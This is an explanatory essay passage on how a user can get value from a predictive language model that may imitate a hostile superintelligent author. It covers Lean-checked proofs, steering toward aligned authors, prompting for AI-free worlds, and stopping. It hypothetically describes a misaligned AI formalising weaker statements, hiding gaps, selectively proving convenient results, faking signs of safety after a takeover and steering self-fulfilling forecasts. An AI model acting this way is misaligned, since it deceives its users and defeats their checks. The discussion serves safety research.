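Some tasks are beyond any human author however well the user words the request or splits it up, and a predictor will almost certainly infer an AI author for them. The user can accept that author and use only output that doesn't require trusting it, try to make the author a well-behaved one, or describe a world in which people had time to do the work without AI. They can also ask the predictor for advice or stop using it for the task.

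### Taking only output that a machine can check

A user who can check an answer by machine doesn't need to know who wrote it. Machine checking works for answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a timetable that must follow a fixed list of rules. In mathematics, the user can ask for a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

A Lean file contains a formal statement of a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, a few standard axioms and results it has already checked. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement is true regardless of the author's motives, unless the kernel has a bug.

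The kernel doesn't check whether the statement is the one the user had in mind. If a statement assumes that a number is both above 5 and below 3, any conclusion follows, and the kernel will accept a worthless proof. An author can also leave a gap with the keyword "sorry" or add a convenient axiom, so the user has to look for both. A formal check also doesn't show that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out.

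These checks matter more when one system writes both the proof and its formalisation. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the model that produced ten results from August 2026 also formalised them. A hostile author could formalise and prove a slightly weaker statement than the one it claimed. The user should therefore write the formal statement, or have a specialist write it, before asking for a proof.

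A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors and returned a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that the Lean version passed could wrongly conclude that the written argument was right.

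They found more technical mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One bound in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five, which makes it weaker. The Lean proof of another bound uses a substantially different argument. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem is probably safe to use, but a mathematician who borrows a lemma from the written paper has to check it separately.

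### The doubts of 2023 and the practice of 2026

Hubinger and colleagues thought relying on machine-checkable proofs was unlikely to work. They wrote that people know how to verify almost none of the outputs they might want from a powerful AI. They also expected any checking method to have vulnerabilities, especially if a person ever sees the output. For the rest of their paper, they mostly assumed that reading a prediction of what a malign superintelligence would write is always fatal.

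The doubt about verification now looks too strong in mathematics. OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to develop the Navier–Stokes solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in the 722 manuscripts OpenAI published in October have a Lean proof.

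OpenAI warned that the results without a formalised proof could contain errors, and some were soon found. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated one paper's argument and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the unformalised proofs.

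Outside mathematics, the doubt mostly still holds. A user can ask for a program with a proof that it meets a specification, but specifications are easy to get wrong. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Nobody knows how to state formally that a plan will keep AI systems safe, and such plans are the kind of work that Hubinger and colleagues most wanted.

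The 2026 releases don't test the worry about reading the output. Mathematicians did read the manuscripts, and one called a paper on his favourite problem so unintelligible that he would have binned it as a journal editor, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). But nobody had any particular reason to think that the model was predicting a hostile author. Someone who does have a reason should work more strictly:

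1. Write the formal statement without the predictor's help.
2. Ask for the Lean proof alone, with no comments or explanation.
3. Check it on an isolated computer, because a Lean file can contain code that runs during checking.
4. Check the finished proof again with a second, independently written kernel.
5. Use the theorem without reading the proof.

This gives up much of the value of a proof, since mathematicians read proofs for their ideas. The AI author still influences which statements get proved. It could prove only the results that suit it, and the user could not tell whether it was unwilling or unable to prove the rest. A true theorem can also do harm, for instance by showing how to break a common encryption method.

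A forecast can be useful even if the user can trust only one of its possible answers. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a prediction that the world will look fine after the release of a powerful AI is useless, since an AI that had taken over could fake the signs. But they think people could probably trust a prediction of disaster, and that it might persuade the developers not to release the system. A hostile AI author could also falsely predict disaster to stop a safe rival, though the immediate harm from believing it would be a delay.

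### Making the AI author more likely to be aligned

If no program can check the output, the user can try to influence which AI the predictor imitates, for example by stating in the prompt that the major laboratories have adopted a safer way of building AI. Hubinger and colleagues' examples of such methods are imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who can consult copies of the model, and whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain.

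Every such report also brings the scene closer to the malign floor. Suppose that no person could have done the work and that the floor is 1 in 10,000. The other numbers in this table are also invented:

| What the request reports | Chance that an AI built later did the work | Share of those AIs that are misaligned | Probability of a misaligned author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how people build AI | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2 | 51% |
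| A safer method, with a 1 in 5 chance of adoption | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 18% |
| A safer method, with a 1 in 50 chance of adoption | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 55% |

A report that is plausible to the predictor reduces the risk considerably, but an implausible one is worse than no report. Even a plausible report leaves an 18% risk, which is far too high for most purposes, so such reports work better as a backup safeguard.

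Changing the training data avoids the probability penalty because it shifts the predictor's expectations before anyone writes a request. Training on accounts of well-behaved AI worked well in Tice and colleagues' small base models. If it lowered the share of misaligned AIs in the first row of the table to 1 in 10, the probability of a misaligned author would fall from 51% to 12%. But only developers can change the training data, and nobody has tested whether this works for an author that the model infers from superhuman work.

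Developers can also train a predictor further on human ratings of how helpful its answers are. Hubinger and colleagues warn that it might then predict a very helpful AI, an AI that is pretending to be helpful, or simply helpful text. All three would earn good ratings, so developers couldn't tell from the ratings which one they got.

### Describing a world without powerful AI

A task that nobody could finish in five years might be possible in fifty, but by then somebody would probably have built powerful AI. The user can describe an event that would prevent this, such as a long halt in the supply of advanced chips, and ask for what people wrote at the end of it. The predicted researchers only have to find the answer, because the user can act on it in the real world.

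This also avoids a problem that would remain even if all AI were aligned. If a predicted world contains predictors, their forecasts can change what happens. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts a share price. If traders act on the forecast and the model takes this into account, it can forecast a fall that comes true because the forecast causes a sell-off. A model that tends to make such forecasts would steer events towards whatever is easiest to predict, which may be bad for people. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world should contain no powerful AI, even harmless AI.

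The malign floor again limits this approach, as do the chips already in use, which would keep working. Suppose people would have a 1 in 20 chance of finishing the work in fifty years without AI, and the floor is 1 in 10,000. A hostile author is then 17% likely if the predictor gives a fifty-year halt a 1 in 100 chance, and 67% likely if it gives the halt a 1 in 1,000 chance. The user should choose the most likely event that would give people enough time, but no event helps with work that people could never do.

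### Asking the predictor how to ask

People are more likely to work out how to use a predictor safely than to solve the alignment problem, so a predictor asked for advice on prompting is more likely to predict a human author than one asked for a solution to alignment. Hubinger and colleagues think it is better to start by asking for this advice.

The user could write the request as the start of a methods paper by a research group that has worked on similar questions, and let the predictor continue it. They could then try the predictor's advice on tasks with known answers and apply the author-line test to the results.

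The user still needs some reason to believe that a predicted human wrote the advice, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. A mistake here has larger consequences, because bad advice affects every later request. A hostile author could recommend a prompt that works well on easy tasks but makes the model predict the same author on the hard one, and the user's tests would not reveal this.

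The predicted researchers might also conclude that no safe method exists. An ordinary user would then know to stop, but a safety-minded laboratory might have used up its whole lead over competitors building the predictor. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want people to keep working on the question themselves. They add that progress now also makes a predictor more likely to predict that people succeed.

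### Using something other than a predictor

Hubinger and colleagues hope that the first models able to transform the world will still have abilities within the human range, and that people can use those models to learn to align the stronger ones that follow. If a task is beyond that range and nobody can check the answer, the sensible choice is to stop asking the predictor.

The user can give the task to an AI assistant, give part of it to human specialists, or leave it undone. An assistant has a more stable character than a predictor, so its developers can test how it behaves. People would still have to review its work.

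Stopping does little harm if nobody is racing to do the same thing, as with most proofs, designs and analyses. It does more harm to a laboratory that wants safety research before a competitor builds something dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues, following the forum post by lucassen and others, argue that such a laboratory can do much better by asking the predictor about a world where something good happened than by hoping it will happen. They say this applies mainly if the predictor puts the chance that a hostile superintelligence already exists well below 50%.

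| Task | What to do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem, or another answer that a program can check | Accept any author and use only checked output | The user or a specialist wrote the statement |
| Software with a complete specification | Ask for a program with a proof | People have reviewed the specification |
| Research that people could do with decades more time | Describe a world without powerful AI | The predictor finds the event believable |
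| A forecast that people will act on | Describe a world without powerful AI, or stop | The same |
| A hard request that the user doesn't know how to word | Ask for a guide that people could have written | The advice works on tasks with known answers |
| A plan that no person could write and no program can check | Stop using the predictor | Reports of safer AI methods are only a backstop |
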